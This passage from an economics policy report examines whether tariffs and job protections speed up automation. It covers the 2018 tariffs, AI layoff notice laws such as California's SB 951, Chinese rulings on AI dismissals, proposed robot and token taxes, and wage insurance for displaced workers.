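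Both findings could therefore be right. The tariffs since 2025 have been both high and unstable, so neither study describes them exactly. The industry evidence is more useful for predicting which factories will automate. The model is more useful for thinking about the national total, although its result depends on assumptions that researchers have tested only on data from a short period.

### Manufacturing jobs after the 2018 tariffs

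The 2018–2019 tariffs offer a direct test of whether reshoring brought jobs, with or without robots. In *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs*, Federal Reserve economists Flaaen and Pierce (2025) tracked monthly employment in 76 manufacturing industries. They measured how much import protection each industry gained, how much foreign retaliation it faced, and how much its input costs rose.

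| Effect of the tariffs | Measure of an industry's exposure | Change in manufacturing employment |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from imports | Share of domestic purchases that come from newly taxed imports | +0.3% |
| Foreign retaliation | Share of output that goes to exports facing new foreign tariffs | −1.0% |
| Higher input costs | Share of costs that goes to newly taxed imported inputs | −1.8% |
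| Total, with rounding | | −2.6%, or about 320,000 jobs |

The gain from protection was small and barely distinguishable from zero. Like the study of uncertainty, this study compares more exposed industries with less exposed ones, so the total is a relative loss and could differ from the national change. The tariffs may also have helped and hurt the same places, because counties with the most protected industries tended to be those whose factories faced the largest increases in input costs.

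*Tariffs Hurt Manufacturing* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of Whirlpool. The company expected to profit from a tariff on imported washing machines, then found that tariffs on steel and aluminum raised its own costs.

Flaaen and Pierce found that employment fell, but they found no clear fall in output. Automation would produce that pattern, since machines let a firm maintain output with fewer workers. But they explain it by the record order backlogs factories had when the tariffs arrived, which let them keep producing for a while. Industries with higher input costs hired fewer people, while in industries that faced retaliation, more workers left or lost their jobs. According to Perrigo, the evidence from 2018 shows no major increase in automation, so higher costs are the likelier cause of the job losses.

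### What washing machines show about cost

Washing machines are a rare case in which a tariff clearly brought factories to the United States. The government taxed washing machines from Mexico and South Korea in 2012 and from China in 2016, and each time manufacturers moved production to another country. The 2018 tariff was much broader, and foreign companies responded by opening American plants.

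The American Economic Association's *The spillover effects of trade wars* (2020) summarizes a study of the washing machine tariff by Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot. Washing machine prices rose by about 12%, or $86 per machine. Dryer prices rose by about $92, although the tariff didn't cover dryers, because stores usually sell the two as a pair at the same price. American brands raised their prices too.

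The tariff created about 1,800 jobs, which the radio station WFDD attributes to LG, Samsung and Whirlpool. Consumers paid about $1.5 billion a year more, while the government collected $82 million in tariff revenue. The study estimates that each job cost consumers about $815,000 a year, more than 12 times the cost of the worker at the invented factory. The average large state subsidy is $12,000 a year for each promised job over ten years, although many of those jobs would have come without it.

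Automation raises this cost per job, because customers pay the higher price whether people or machines assemble the product. If the new production had needed only 900 workers, the tariff would have cost consumers about $1.6 million per job each year.

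## Current proposals to protect jobs from AI

Governments designed most older job protections for factories. The newest ones cover offices, call centers and software teams, where workers usually compete with AI services. By early December 2026, the measures American states had adopted mostly required firms to report AI layoffs, which changes firms' costs very little. Some Chinese rulings make it expensive to replace current employees, and a tax on replacing workers would do the same. Such measures could speed up automation by discouraging hiring.

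Researchers do not seem to have measured how any of these policies affects the use of AI, so the effects described below are inferences from cost calculations and studies of older rules.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Cost it changes |
|---|---|---|
| New York's question about AI on layoff notices | In use since 2025 | Almost none |
| Connecticut's similar rule | In force since October 2026 | Almost none |
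| California's SB 951 | Signed in September 2026 | Almost none |
| Warner–Hawley reporting bill | Before Congress | Paperwork |
| Chinese rulings on AI dismissals | Published in December 2025 and April 2026 | Raises the cost of replacing present staff |
| Sanders "robot tax" | Proposal in a 2025 report | Would raise the cost of replacing workers |
| Credits for training and hiring | House bills | Would lower the cost of training staff and of hiring some graduates |

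### Notices and reports

The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' written notice of a large layoff. Several states have their own versions, and new rules add questions about AI to them.

New York added its question in 2025, and no employer cited AI in a notice over the following year, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told her that the checkbox will mean little until the state explains what counts and whether answering is mandatory. The legislature tried to go further in June 2026 by passing a bill under which businesses with more than 50 employees may have to report every year on how AI affects their hiring, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill's sponsors were still urging Governor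 Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

Connecticut's rule, part of a broader AI law, took effect in October. In 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed that companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the totals. House members introduced a version in June 2026, and both were still bills on December 3, according to Giella.

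California's SB 951 is the most detailed of the state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951*, 2026). It applies to employers that already have to give notice of a mass layoff, a closure or a long-distance move. If AI or other automation caused the event "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must list the number of jobs lost for that reason, their occupations and locations, the tasks the technology will take over from the workers, and the type of technology. The state will publish summaries every quarter. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, but the text doesn't include one, and most California laws take effect on January 1.

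An early draft of the bill required 90 days' notice of any AI displacement that affected 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). It also gave displaced staff at firms with more than 100 workers the right to bid first on other positions. The legislature dropped both provisions. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law leaves the thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged.

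A firm with no work for its staff during the 60 days would pay about $10,700 for each worker who costs $65,000 a year. But California employers already bore that cost before SB 951, which adds some paperwork and a public label. Those additions are unlikely to change whether a firm chooses a worker or an AI service. A firm might rush a planned layoff before the law takes effect, but it would gain little.

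Another law Newsom signed that day stops employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). It doesn't restrict the reasons for dismissal, so a manager can still dismiss 50 people because AI will do their work.

### What employers call an AI layoff

Notice rules are more likely to change how firms describe layoffs than how many they make. Giella reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that counts announced job cuts, found that American employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total. In New York's official notices for a full year, employers blamed AI for no layoffs. The two counts cover different periods, and many of the national cuts happened outside New York, but it would be surprising if none of New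 York's layoffs belonged among the cuts blamed on AI.

In a survey of 1,000 hiring managers, 59% admitted emphasizing AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), the committee's analysis of the bill. Telling investors about AI makes a company seem efficient and modern, but ticking a box for AI on a government form brings no benefit and may attract attention from unions and regulators.

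The cause of a layoff is often unclear. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, argued that almost no layoff has a single cause, and that none of more than 160 New York notices had attributed the cuts solely to AI. The committee agreed and widened the test from "in whole" to "in whole or in substantial part". This makes the rule harder to avoid but lets employers judge what counts as "substantial".

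Some AI layoffs would probably fall outside even the wider test. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff cite Oracle, which laid off about 30,000 people in March 2026 to help pay for data centers. The test in SB 951 is whether a technology replaced or automated the positions, and positions cut only to free up cash would not meet it.

A misleading label on a layoff does little harm while it is used only for statistics. If a government taxed or penalized layoffs that firms attribute to AI, many more firms would have reason to call an AI layoff a restructuring.

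### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

SB 951 covers only people who lose a job. Under California law, a mass layoff is when an establishment with at least 75 workers lays off 50 or more of them within 30 days. Suppose a call center has 100 agents, 30% of them leave each year, and an AI service can take over their calls. If the company stops hiring, it will have 49 agents after two years without having laid anyone off or had to file a notice.

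A summer 2026 version of the bill would have required employers to tell the state whenever they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final law instead requires a state report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028, which may include recommendations on such a notice. Until then, California will have an official count of AI layoffs but not of positions that firms chose not to fill. The layoff notice rule may lead a few firms to cut jobs through attrition instead of layoffs, though the incentive is weak.

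Firms are probably cutting jobs this way. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records from ADP to follow workers after generative AI tools spread in late 2022. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. This is what would happen if employers kept their experienced staff and hired fewer beginners.

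The study can't fully separate the effect of AI from other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in the same period, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The pattern holds when the economists compare workers within the same firm and when they leave out technology firms, so those causes are less likely to explain all of it.

European evidence on whole firms is more reassuring. Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms and found that adopting AI raised labor productivity by about 4%, with no loss of jobs in the short run. With employment unchanged, this implies that output also rose by about 4%, so the scale effect was large enough to offset any substitution. The result covers only the first years of adoption, when firms may still employ people they will not replace when they leave. A firm could also keep the same number of workers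 while replacing junior positions with senior ones.

The European Central Bank found that firms which use AI to cut labor costs hire less. The average firm can still lose no jobs if most firms adopt AI for other reasons, such as improving a product. Job protections that make workers more expensive could therefore backfire, because they give more firms a reason to use AI to cut labor costs. This is an inference, because the finding does not show that a policy changed firms' motives.

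### Renting AI instead of buying a machine

The hypothetical factory has to spend $400,000 on its machine. If it no longer needs the machine after a year and can't resell it, it loses most of that money. An AI service might cost $60,000 a year, and the customer can usually cancel it, so the sunk cost (money already spent that can't be recovered) is much smaller.

Firms that rent AI therefore have less reason to wait than firms that buy machines. If machine prices will fall by 20% next year, a factory that buys a $400,000 machine now pays $80,000 more than it would by waiting. A firm that rents an AI service can start now and still pay the lower fee next year. Doubts about future policy also matter less. The firm in the tariff example put off moving its production home because it might have regretted buying the machine, but a firm that regrets an AI subscription can cancel it.

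A wage subsidy could also, in principle, bring back jobs lost to rented AI, which it could rarely do for jobs lost to a robot. After the factory has paid for its robot, running it costs only $8,000 a year, and no plausible subsidy would make a $65,000 worker cheaper than that. If the factory instead rents an AI service for $60,000 a year, an annual subsidy of $6,000 would make the worker cheaper again, even after the switch. The subsidy would have to keep growing if the price of AI kept falling.

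Adopting AI does involve some sunk costs, such as connecting the service to the firm's records and reorganizing the staff around it.

AI also tends to take over part of a job. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that experts expect changed tasks more than mass unemployment. Changed tasks can still reduce the number of jobs. If AI does a third of the work of each of 30 clerks, and the firm has no additional work for them, it needs only 20. AI has not replaced any particular clerk, so it is hard to tell which departures it caused, whereas a robot takes over an identifiable station.

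A policy that depends on identifying which workers AI replaced is hard to apply. A firm can rent an AI service while everyone is still employed, let ten clerks leave over the next few years, and never make a decision that looks like replacing a person with AI.

### Chinese rulings on dismissal

China's courts and arbitration panels have gone further than the American states. In the best-known case, a technology company in Hangzhou employed Zhou to check AI models' answers. When AI models took over the work, the company offered him a lower position and cut his pay from 25,000 yuan a month to 15,000. He refused and the company dismissed him, according to *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), an article on the city's official website.

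Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out, and the company relied on this rule. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case in late April 2026, held that the rule covers events like a relocation or a merger, but not replacing someone with AI. It also held that offering the worker another job at 40% less pay was not reasonable. Pak (2026), in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, adds that the ruling came as China's leaders were pushing industries to adopt AI widely.

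An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached a similar conclusion about a man who collected map data. He had been with his employer since 2009, and in early 2024 the company automated all of this work, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The panel reasoned that the company had chosen AI to stay competitive, so it could not pass the risk of that choice to the employee. The city published the decision as a model case in December 2025.

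These decisions make it more expensive to dismiss a worker whose job AI takes over, but they don't forbid a company to use AI for the work. In Zhou's case the company had already offered 311,695 yuan, about a year's pay, and he wanted more. If, for illustration, the AI cost a fifth of his salary, the company would save 240,000 yuan a year and recover that offer in about 16 months, or in about 31 months if it had to pay twice as much. A company that expects AI to do the job for five years would still save money, so the ruling probably slows this kind of replacement without stopping it. The ruling protects workers most when replacing them with AI would save the company only a little money.

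The effect on new hires could be larger. In the invented factory, the yearly chance of dismissing a new worker was 10%. A company hiring someone to check AI answers in 2026 might reasonably think there is a 50% chance that AI will take over the job within two years. If dismissal then costs 311,695 yuan, the expected cost is about 78,000 yuan a year on top of a salary of 300,000. The rule therefore discourages hiring most in the occupations where AI is advancing fastest, the ones it is supposed to protect. Instead of hiring, a company could give the work to a contractor, or wait and let AI do it from the start.

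A company that can't cite AI as the reason for a dismissal may also relabel it, citing falling orders or poor performance instead, though it would have to persuade an arbitrator. Companies have little reason to rush dismissals, since a court applies its reading of the law to past dismissals as well as future ones.

There are few such rulings, and a city court's decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere in China. The law may soon change. Zhang (2026) reports in *Surge in AI-related court cases* that the State Council, China's cabinet, said in May 2026 that it was working on comprehensive AI legislation.

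### Taxes on replacing workers

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate labor committee published a report proposing a "robot tax" on large corporations, with the revenue going to workers harmed by AI. The tax remains a proposal, and Giella's December 2026 account of federal measures mentions only bills.

The effect of a tax would depend on what the government taxed. Suppose it charged a firm $10,000 for each employee it replaced with AI, starting in 2028. In 2027, a clerk costs $65,000 and an AI service that can do the clerk's job costs $67,000, but the firm expects the service to cost $60,000 from 2028. Without the tax, the firm would wait until 2028 to switch. The tax would lead it to lay off the clerk a year earlier, because switching in 2027 costs an extra $2,000 but avoids the $10,000 charge.

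That rush would happen only where the firm expected to switch anyway. If the service never cost less than $64,500, the firm would need 20 years to recover the tax from savings of $500 a year, so the clerk would keep the job. The tax would protect people from replacements that save the firm almost nothing but speed up some that save it more.

A tax on the use of AI, set at 10% of the fee, would raise the price of the $60,000 service to $66,000 in every year the firm used it. The firm could not avoid the tax by renting early, whereas a factory can escape a future tax on purchases by buying its robot now. Firms would also have no reason to relabel layoffs, because they would owe the tax whether or not anyone lost a job. The drawback is that the tax would also fall on AI that helps workers do more, and on uses that never threatened anyone's job.

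A tax on layoffs, like strict dismissal law, would burden established employers but not start-ups that never hired people for the task.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announced a bill that would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers, rather than target layoffs directly. If the payment doesn't depend on how many people a firm dismisses, it gives the firm no reason to rush layoffs or hide their cause, but it also gives the firm no reason to keep workers.

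### Credits for training and hiring

Many recent bills in Congress would pay for training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The *SKILL Act*, a House bill by Sam Liccardo of California, would give a tax credit to businesses that contribute to training programs run with colleges. An employer would get $2,500 for each student who completes a program and another $2,500 for each graduate it hires, according to San José Spotlight's *Silicon Valley lawmaker wants to prepare students for AI workforce*.

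A hiring credit helps with new positions, where dismissal rules do harm, but it is small. If a graduate stays for four years, $2,500 comes to $625 a year, about 1% of the cost of a $65,000 worker and slightly less than Indiana paid Carrier per job. It would change a firm's decision only if the AI service and the graduate cost nearly the same. Firms would also collect it for graduates they were going to hire anyway.

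The *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, would let businesses claim 30% of what they spend on teaching current employees to use, manage and build AI systems, up to $2,500 per worker a year, MeriTalk reports. A firm would reach the limit by spending about $8,300 on one worker in a year.

This credit would probably speed up the adoption of AI, because training is one of the costs of adopting it. Whether that counts as automation depends on what people learn. A claims clerk who learns to supervise an AI service becomes more productive, but the credit would also pay to train a programmer who may then build an AI system that does the clerk's job. In the European study, productivity gains were larger at firms that spent more on training, which suggests that a subsidy could make AI worthwhile for more firms. But those firms chose to train their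 staff, and firms that do so only to get the credit might gain less.

Neither bill gives firms much reason to lay workers off sooner. Firms might even delay some training or hiring until the credit begins.

### Which protections could speed up automation

Among these measures, limits on dismissing people whom AI replaces are the most likely to speed up automation, because they lead firms to use AI instead of hiring. The evidence is moderate and indirect, since it comes from studies of American court rulings and European reforms that did not involve AI. Erik Canton's survey covers AI and suggests the opposite for large firms, so for the first few years such limits may slow adoption at established employers more than they speed it up elsewhere.

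A tax on AI layoffs would discourage hiring in the same way and could also prompt firms to lay workers off early, between its announcement and its start. The prediction of early layoffs is based on calculation, because economists have not observed how firms respond when a country announces such a tax. Subsidized AI training plausibly affects adoption, but the only evidence is a comparison between firms. Its effect on the number of jobs is probably weaker.

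The strongest evidence that a worker protection speeds up automation concerns the minimum wage and comes from factories that import robots. Few of the occupations in the AI proposals pay near the minimum, though some call center and clerical jobs do. In those jobs, a higher minimum wage and a cheaper AI service would both encourage employers to automate.

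## Alternatives that economists propose

Governments that protect particular jobs have to guess which ones are at risk, and the firms that know have reasons not to tell them. Many economists would rather avoid guessing. Some would tax work less and machines more, some would set stricter terms for firms that receive public money, and some would insure workers against job loss instead of protecting their jobs.

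### Lower taxes on work and higher taxes on machines

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the United States taxed labor at 25.5% and capital at 10% in the 2010s. They calculated that rates of 18.22% on labor and 26.65% on capital would serve households best while raising the same revenue. The actual tax rate on equipment has since fallen to about 5%.

Their calculation follows a standard rule of public finance, which is to tax lightly whatever people would supply much less of if the tax rose. In simplified notation:

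capital: t / (1 − t) = m / e

labor: t / (1 − t) = m / e − j

Here t is the tax rate, and e is the percentage by which people save or work more when they keep 1% more of the return. The term m is larger when the government needs revenue more urgently, and j accounts for the harm of losing a job. Displaced workers typically earn 5% to 25% less permanently, so a job is worth more to them than their next best option, and firms left to themselves employ too few people. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a loss of 15%.

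The paper sets e at 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labor, and its results imply that m is about 0.24 and j about 0.11. The right-hand side of the formula is then 0.36 for capital and 0.22 for labor, which gives tax rates of 27% and 18%. If j were zero and m stayed the same, the labor tax rate would be about 25%, almost exactly the current rate. The argument for cutting taxes on work therefore depends on j, which measures how much people lose when they lose a job.

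Suppose a machine at the invented factory costs $62,000 a year, including today's 5% tax, and the worker costs $65,000, so the factory buys the machine. At the proposed rates, the machine would cost about $67,500. If the worker's take-home pay stayed the same, the worker would cost the firm about $59,200, so the factory would keep the worker. In practice, some of the tax cut would go to higher pay, so the gap would be smaller.

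In the model, the new rates raise employment by 4% and leave 3.3% fewer workers displaced by automation. They cost the government nothing because the higher tax on capital pays for the lower tax on labor. Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out a version that gives up as much revenue as the capital tax cuts made between 2000 and the mid-2010s. It would have cost about $32,000 per job, a fifth of what those cuts cost per job.

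The main objection is that savers and investors may respond much more strongly than the model assumes. In the published discussion, the economist Robert Hall called a value below 1 for this response extremely low. He suggested that the best tax on capital would be around 10% if the supply of capital responded without limit, as many older models assume. Doubling e for capital, with m unchanged, lowers the best rate from 27% to about 15%. All of these rates are above today's 5%, so the case for raising the tax is more secure than the case for any particular rate. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the gains in employment are about half as large if capital markets are as flawed as labor markets.

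### A tax on automation

A government may be unable to raise taxes on capital, because owners have political influence or could move their money abroad. For that case Acemoglu and colleagues propose an automation tax, a tax on replacing workers with machines in particular tasks. With other taxes as they were in the 2010s, the best rate in their model is 10.15%. A firm would then automate a task only if the machine cut its cost by more than 10.15%. For a worker who costs $65,000, the machine would have to save about $6,600 a year:

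| Machine's yearly cost | Saving | Without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $62,000 | 4.6% | Machine | Worker |
| $59,000 | 9.2% | Machine | Worker |
| $58,000 | 10.8% | Machine | Machine |
| $30,000 | 53.8% | Machine | Machine |

The tax stops the "so-so automation" in the first two rows. In the model, it raises employment by 1.14% and lowers output by only 0.1%. It also brings in revenue.

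Acemoglu and colleagues find that a government with an automation tax should raise it to 12.9% and lower its general tax on capital from 10% to 8.39%, which would increase employment by 1.59%. The lower capital tax encourages firms to use more equipment in tasks that machines already do, which helps workers, while the automation tax discourages only automating tasks that people still do. A flat tax on robots would discourage both kinds of investment.

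This distinction also makes the tax hard to collect. A tax office can see that a company bought software, but not which tasks the software took over. Lawrence Katz pointed out that American tax law sorts equipment by type and by how long it lasts, and that two programs in the same category may have opposite effects on workers. He expected companies to relabel their purchases. Eric Zwick gave the example of consultants who, after Congress introduced bonus depreciation, built a business out of reclassifying parts of new buildings as equipment that qualified for it.

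Even an honest official could misjudge a technology. Katz's example is the self-driving long-haul truck, which might replace many drivers and save little at first. It might also make long-distance transport so cheap that it opens new markets and creates jobs in local trucking and warehouses. He thought subsidizing the wages of the workers most at risk would be more practical. Acemoglu agreed that the practical side of the tax needed more thought, and said that cutting payroll taxes and the subsidy to capital would help even without the tax.

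In *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (Chicago Booth Review, September 2026), Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, avoids the problem of defining automation by suggesting a tax on the tokens a firm uses, the units of text that AI companies meter and bill. The employer's share of payroll tax on the invented factory's worker is about $3,500 a year. A token tax of about 6% would add the same amount to the fee for a $60,000 AI service. Rajan would start with a lower rate and raise it gradually.

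A token tax is much easier to collect than an automation tax, although foreign AI providers would be harder to track. Like any tax on AI use, it would fall even on AI that helps workers do more. A fixed charge per token would also become a larger share of the price as tokens became cheaper, a problem that a tax set as a percentage of the fee would avoid.

### When layoffs take customers from rivals

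*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a different reason for taxing automation, which would apply even if a government cared only about profits. In its model, a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings. The people it lays off then buy less from every firm in the market, so most of the lost sales fall on its rivals. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the firms as a group.

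The proportions in this example come from the paper, and the other numbers are invented. Ten firms compete, each worker costs $65,000 a year, and AI does the same job for 30% of that, which saves $45,500. People who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income elsewhere, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products. Each layoff therefore cuts the ten firms' combined sales by $22,750, but the firm that made it loses only $2,275 of that. Fitting AI into the business costs more with each job replaced, reaching $65,000 for the last one.

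In words, the formulas are:

share of jobs each firm automates = (saving − lost sales ÷ number of firms) ÷ cost of fitting AI to the last job

share that would be best for all firms = (saving − lost sales) ÷ cost of fitting AI to the last job

If each firm decided alone, it would automate 66.5% of its jobs and earn about $760 a year more per original job than with no automation. If every firm automated only 35%, each would earn about $4,000 more. No firm gains by holding back alone, because its rivals' layoffs shrink its sales anyway. A tax of $20,475 per automated job, equal to the sales its rivals lose, would correct this.

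This tax is several times the $6,600 threshold under the automation tax of Acemoglu and colleagues, so it matters how much the result depends on its assumptions. Some assumptions affect only the size of the tax, which would fall to $8,775 if displaced workers recovered 70% of their income instead of 30%. But if they recovered all of it, or if there were only one firm in the market, there would be nothing for the tax to correct.

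The assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products is harder to accept, since few people spend half their pay on insurance or software. If they spent 5%, the tax would be about $2,000. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. That is fair, but the argument is then about the whole economy, where other things adjust.

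How much firms automate depends partly on what the owners do with their gains. In the basic model, owners spend none of their gains on the industry's products. If they spent half there, the same share as workers do, each firm in the example would automate 63.6% of its jobs instead of 66.5%, still far above the 35% that would be best for all the firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect owners to spend less than half there, because wealthy people save more and buy luxuries.

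If owners save more, interest rates should fall until someone borrows and spends the money, restoring total demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this, and say demand is lost only when rates can't fall far enough, as when they are already near zero, or when displaced workers can't borrow to get through the transition. They also note that business investment contributed more to American growth than consumer spending did in early 2026. They read this as an early sign of strain, but we would also expect it if savings were going into investment as usual.

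The model therefore supports the tax strongly in a deep slump and weakly in an investment boom. No direct evidence supports the model yet. Its distinctive prediction is that profits would fall while firms laid off large numbers of people, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement is not yet large enough to show this. They also warn that a tax in one country could push the use of AI abroad.

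Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on capital income would not slow automation at all. This seems to contradict Acemoglu and colleagues because the two papers consider different taxes. The first is a tax on profits after the firm has deducted every cost, including the AI, so the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. Acemoglu and colleagues would raise the cost of the machine itself, for instance by making firms deduct it more slowly.

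### Stricter deals with firms

Tax changes on this scale need a majority in Congress, while a state can rewrite its next plant deal on its own. Bartik estimates in *Bringing Jobs to People* that typical tax incentives and cash grants cost $196,000 for each job they actually create, compared with $34,000 for services such as training designed for one employer or technical advice to small manufacturers. Small firms often train too little because they fear that trained workers will leave, so a community college course can be worth much more to them than it costs.

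Bartik derives the $34,000 from estimates that these services raise a firm's productivity by at least five times what they cost, not from a direct count of jobs. Much of the advice is about upgrading technology, so the service that creates jobs most cheaply may also speed up automation. It adds jobs only if the firm's lower costs bring in enough new orders.

The best recent evidence on large deals comes from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of State and Local Incentives* (Bartik, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which studied 50 of the largest clean-energy projects, mostly electric vehicle and battery plants. States and cities had offered about $29 billion for some 96,000 promised jobs, or about $300,000 per job. The paper used a model of regional economies to estimate how much each project would add to state residents' incomes over 20 years. The estimated gain exceeded the cost of the incentives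 for 35 projects, and the typical project returned $1.47 for every dollar of incentives.

Incentives returned less on projects with few jobs. According to the Upjohn Institute's *New study* (2026), incentives for vehicle and battery plants typically returned $2.34 per dollar, while those for the other projects, which included wind and solar farms and fuel plants, returned 83 cents. None of the ten projects with the most expensive incentives per job paid off. The taxes or spending cuts that fund a very large package also eliminate jobs.

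The Upjohn Institute's *When do public subsidies for clean energy projects pay off* (2026) reports a median subsidy of about $33,000 per job for each year the job lasts, and finds that costs tend to exceed benefits above about $100,000. This suggests limiting the subsidy per job.

A limit on the subsidy per job can also discourage automation if the state applies it to the jobs that exist each year rather than the number promised. Suppose a plant has 1,000 workers and the state pays at most $20,000 a year per job. A plant that collects the full $20 million loses $20,000 a year for each job it automates, so it keeps workers whose replacement would save less than that. But a plant that collects only $12 million can cut 400 jobs without losing any subsidy, so the limit, like a headcount floor, doesn't discourage it from automating those jobs.

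Repayment clauses can close that gap if they apply to each job. Suppose a state pays $120,000 per job in advance, about the average for large deals, in return for ten years of employment. If it takes back $12,000 for each year that a job is missing, a machine that saves $3,000 a year isn't worth buying. Carrier's training grant, by contrast, let Indiana waive repayment because of unforeseen industry trends, a phrase that could easily cover automation. Bartik and colleagues recommend clawbacks for a simpler purpose, to recover money when a company cancels a project or cuts it back. But a firm planning to automate will ask for more money or sign with a state that has looser terms.

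Bartik and colleagues also found that a dollar spent on training or infrastructure does about 50% more good than a dollar given as cash. Bartik (2026), presenting the study, reported that returns on projects were more than 50% higher where the employment rate was five percentage points lower.

The study's benefits are projections from a model rather than measurements of what happened after the plants opened. Its estimate that the typical project had a 78% chance of going elsewhere without the incentive also comes from the model. That is far above the 2% to 25% Bartik found for ordinary deals, mainly because these incentives were so large. RMI, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, helped fund the study. The study also doesn't consider automation. If a battery plant replaces a third of its workers with machines in its second decade, the state will have paid more per year of work than it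 planned, and some projects projected to pay off will not.

Politics is another obstacle. Surveys suggest that voters are more likely to re-elect a governor who offers companies large incentives, and training programs are harder to advertise. Bartik therefore suggests that the federal government could cap the largest packages and give distressed areas $23 billion a year for business services.

### Insurance for workers

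A stricter deal still ties the money to one employer. Wage insurance instead goes to workers who lose their jobs and have to take lower-paid ones, covering part of the difference in pay.

The United States tried wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. If the new job paid less than $50,000, the government paid half the gap between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years. The press operator in the invented factory earned $45,500, so if the operator found work at $35,500, the insurance would add $5,000 a year.

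Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared displaced workers just above the minimum age for wage insurance with those just below it. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. This is probably because unemployment benefits stop when someone takes a job, whereas wage insurance starts only then. The program paid for itself, because people who return to work sooner pay more tax and draw less in benefits.

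The comparison is convincing for workers around 50 who lost jobs to trade. A 30-year-old programmer might respond differently, especially if AI were shrinking the whole occupation and leaving few similar jobs. Critics of wage insurance also worry that it subsidizes low-wage employers.

Robert Litan, an economist who has argued for wage insurance for many years, now proposes a version for workers displaced by AI and sets out its design and costs in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. A rough calculation suggests that insurance on the terms of the old trade program would be cheap. If everyone affected by the 142,393 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026 had received the full $10,000, the bill would have been about $1.4 billion, less than 3% of what states and cities spend each year on business incentives. The cost would rise if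 layoffs did, and limiting the insurance to AI layoffs would mean deciding which layoffs AI caused. Covering everyone who loses a job would avoid that question but cost more.

Neither design helps the young workers whom employers never hire. A 2021 unemployment bill from Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet would have gone some way toward covering them by creating a weekly allowance for job seekers who don't qualify for ordinary benefits, such as recent graduates. It would also have required every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and to replace more of a worker's lost pay. The main objection, as with other proposals for longer and higher benefits, is that some people will take longer to find work.

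### Who pays for the insurance

Insurance helps the worker, but it barely affects the firm's choice between a worker and a machine. The factory compares $65,000 with $62,000 whether or not the government will later support the person it lays off. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, better support leads firms to automate slightly more, because their former employees keep buying. In the example with ten firms, when displaced workers recover 70% of their income instead of 30%, the share of automated jobs rises from 66.5% to 68.5%. The share that would be best for all firms rises more, from 35% to 55%, so automation does less damage.

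The way the government raises the money can change the firm's choice. Suppose that a laid-off worker collects $10,400 in benefits, and that firms lay off one worker in ten each year. A payroll tax would have to raise $1,040 per worker. A layoff tax would charge the firm $10,400 each time, which comes to $1,560 a year if the firm spreads it in the same way as the price of a machine. The table shows how cheap a machine would have to be before the factory chose it over a $65,000 worker:

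| Source of the money | To replace a present worker | To fill a new position |
|---|---|---|
| General taxes that don't fall on payroll | Below $65,000 | Below $65,000 |
| Payroll tax | Below $66,040 | Below $66,040 |
| Layoff tax | Below $63,440 | Below $66,040 |

The layoff tax protects current workers, while the payroll tax puts their jobs at greater risk. The two taxes have the same effect on new positions if a new hire has a one-in-ten chance of losing the job each year. In occupations where that chance is higher, the layoff tax would discourage hiring more than the payroll tax. The payroll tax would matter less if workers bore some of it through lower wages.

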